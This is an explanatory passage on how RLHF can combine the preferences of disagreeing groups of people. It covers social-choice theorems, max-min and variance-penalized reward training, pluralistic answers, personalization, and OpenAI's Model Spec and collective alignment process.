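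Arrow's theorem applies when the developer has only people's rankings and any ranking is possible. It does not rule out taking a weighted mean of scores that are comparable between people. Majority cycles can't occur with some kinds of preferences, such as when everyone has an ideal answer length and likes answers less the further they are from it.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) also applies a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen proved that no rule can always follow unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each settle a private matter for themselves. The conflict arises when people care about what others receive, for example when a user doesn't want anyone to read violent fiction. It doesn't arise if users care only about their own answers and each can get a different one.

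Voting theory also usually assumes a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a language model can give a vast number of possible responses and changes as training continues. A developer may therefore be able to find a new response that every group prefers to the current options, which a voting rule can't do because it only chooses among the options it is given.

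### Weighted means and max-min training

The most direct way to combine preferences is to choose a welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's rewards into one number. If the function is a weighted mean, the developer trains a reward model for each group, multiplies each reward by the group's weight and adds the results. The developer then trains the language model using the total as its reward.

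The weights can decide the outcome. In the example with three groups, raising group 1's weight from 55% to 58% changes the winner from B to A. For C to win, group 3 would need about 44% of the weight if the other two groups kept the same weights relative to each other. A developer can set the weights by population share, but then has to decide whether the population is the platform's users, a country's residents or everyone the model might affect.

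Max-min training instead tries to improve the result for whichever group is worst off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this in two stages:

1. They start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts all of that person's comparisons. They retrain each model on its assigned raters and repeat until the groups settle. This requires persistent rater IDs, but no demographic answers.
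2. They estimate how well the current language model does by each group's reward, find the group with the lowest result, and train the language model to improve that group's reward. They repeat this as the worst-off group changes.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated users with opposing preferences. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy was 72.8% for the majority and 48.8% for the minority. When it was ten times as large, accuracy for the minority fell to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing.

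The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model, Tulu 2 7B. Each cell lists the majority group's figure first. The last row uses groups in a ratio of ten to one.

| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
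| One reward, unequal groups | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Max-min training raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over a single reward model trained on unequal groups, with no visible loss for the majority. But the reward models used in max-min training seem to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. When the single reward model was also trained on equal groups, the minority's gain from max-min training was only 2 to 8 points. The test had 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Balancing the data may therefore provide much of the benefit.

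Max-min training also requires a common zero point for the groups' rewards, but comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey. Subtracting 0.2 from all of group 1's values in the example would leave its comparisons unchanged. But C's lowest score would fall to 0.25, so max-min would choose B instead, whose lowest score would still be 0.30. Choosing by weighted mean would give the same result as before, because every response's mean would fall by the same amount.

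Someone also has to decide how many groups there are. With two groups, max-min can still ignore a dissenting minority inside one of them. If every rater is a separate group, one careless or hostile person can control the training. Even in the simple example, choosing C leaves group 1, which has 55% of users, worst off. A language model could raise the lowest group average from 0.45 to 0.52 by giving C 73% of the time and B 27%, but individual users would still sometimes get the response they liked less.

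Both approaches are also difficult to run. *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. It proposes a way to mix preferences after the main training that takes less computation, but the developer still has to decide what the mixture should achieve.

### Penalizing contested responses

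A developer can also keep one reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each response. The language model then loses reward for responses whose scores vary widely.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which some raters were told to pick the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which instruction a rater had followed. They then gave the model pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply higher. They also checked how often its scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on harmless prompts.

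| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low end is the score that the model predicts a response will exceed 99% of the time. Using this score nearly halved the failure rate compared with an ordinary model trained on the same data, and lowered agreement on helpfulness by two points. But the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method protects a minority of raters. It also tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot on them.

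*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses a weakness in one version of this method. If each response's scores follow a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the absolute size of either.

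The solution is to add two yes/no labels for each response, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. If the standards are set at 0 and 1, a response with an 84% chance of meeting the low standard and a 16% chance of meeting the high one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 2.

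On four datasets with split votes, the method improved both reward models and the language models that used them. However, the extra labels came from existing reward models or language-model judges, so the estimated spread may reflect how those models score responses as well as how much raters disagree.

The choice of penalty size can also reverse the result. In the example with three groups, the standard deviations are 0.45 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.06 for C. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean leaves B ahead of C, 0.46 to 0.43, but subtracting two puts C ahead, 0.38 to 0.30.

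Penalizing responses that annotators disagree about could discourage insults that hurt a minority, but it could also discourage accurate information that a minority dislikes. The developer has to decide which kinds of disagreement should count against a response.

### Answers that present several views

On some questions, the model can describe the disagreement without taking a side. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable.

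Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train for it directly. Their data comes from a collection of 218,000 social situations, each paired with several perspectives that a machine wrote and people reviewed. The language model lists perspectives on a situation and then summarizes them. Its reward has three parts:

- **Coverage** is the share of the reference perspectives that appear in the response. A similarity model makes the matches, and each perspective can match only one other.
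- **Uniqueness** is the number of distinct perspectives in the response divided by the number it lists.
- **Format** is a small bonus for following the required layout.

Suppose there are five reference perspectives and the model lists four, two of which are nearly the same. If the model's list matches three of the references, coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 3/4. The uniqueness term penalizes the model for padding its answer with reworded copies.

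A model with 3 billion parameters had an average coverage score of 27.2 out of 100 when it was simply asked for several perspectives before training, and 46.7 after training. By another measure of coverage, the trained model scored 37.4% higher than a model with 20 billion parameters. The average score fell from 54.6 for situations with five reference perspectives to 42.3 for those with ten.

These scores measure how well the model reproduces a list of views, and someone has to decide what belongs on the list. The coverage reward also counts every reference perspective equally, whether 5% or 95% of people hold it. That helps keep minority views in the answer, but can give users a false impression of how common those views are. Presenting several views also doesn't settle how the model should act, such as whether it should provide instructions that some raters consider dangerous.

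### Steering the model for each user

Much less compromise is needed if users can get different answers. In the three-group example, giving each group its favorite response raises the weighted mean score from 0.62 to 0.845 and the worst-off group's score to 0.60.

Barreto and colleagues tested how well their reward-feature model could do this without retraining the language model. For each test prompt, two versions of Google's Gemma 2 wrote 20 responses each. An ordinary reward model then picked the best response from the set, and so did a reward model adapted to the user with 30 comparisons. The 500 simulated users preferred the adapted model's choice more often, and its advantage grew as the number of candidate responses rose to 40. A developer using this method would have to pay to generate all the candidates.

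The researchers also used existing reward models as stand-in users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. After training on all but one of them, the method adapted to the held-out model with 50 comparisons. In most cases, it predicted the held-out model's preferences at least as well as an ordinary reward model did. But the researchers kept only comparisons on which at least three stand-in users disagreed with the majority, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary prompts.

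Evidence from real people is mixed: personalization helped in Singh and colleagues' test but not in Eldagla and colleagues'.

Modeling the original raters is also not enough to adapt a model to its users. The model needs a default until it has learned a new user's preferences from comparisons, instructions or past conversations, so the developer still has to choose among the aggregation rules.

Someone also has to decide which preferences the model should refuse to follow. A user may prefer flattery to an accurate answer, or want help harassing someone. Personalization does not protect the person being harassed, because the reward for that user leaves out the victim's preferences.

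### A fixed core with variation outside it

A developer can set rules that apply to everyone and let answers vary within them. If a rule forbids response A in the example, groups 1 and 2 get B and group 3 gets C. The weighted mean is then 0.68, which is lower than with unrestricted personalization but higher than with any single response. The developer still has to decide which rules those should be and who may change them.

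Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganizes the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. It also explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what a user wants.

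OpenAI has asked the public about these rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger process, from collecting preferences to changing the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts where the ideal behavior might be subjective. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices.

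OpenAI then had a language model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average doesn't show whether everyone disagreed with about a fifth of the rankings or some groups disagreed with far more.

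OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

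OpenAI's staff chose which proposals to adopt, postponing some and rejecting others for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company focused on preferences that participants shared, and was less likely to make changes at the higher levels of its instruction hierarchy. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It acknowledges that disagreements can reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could create several defaults.

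This exercise may have collected enough data to begin modeling individuals. Each participant completed 5 to 20 rankings of four responses. Each ranking gives six pairwise comparisons, so each participant supplied 30 to 120 comparisons, although those from the same ranking are not independent. OpenAI published the dataset and describes using it to revise shared rules, but not to train a reward model for each participant.

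In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* again named collective alignment as a way for the public to influence model behavior. OpenAI doesn't say in any of these publications whether it has used per-rater reward models to train a production model, and it says little about how it combines individual raters' labels in training.
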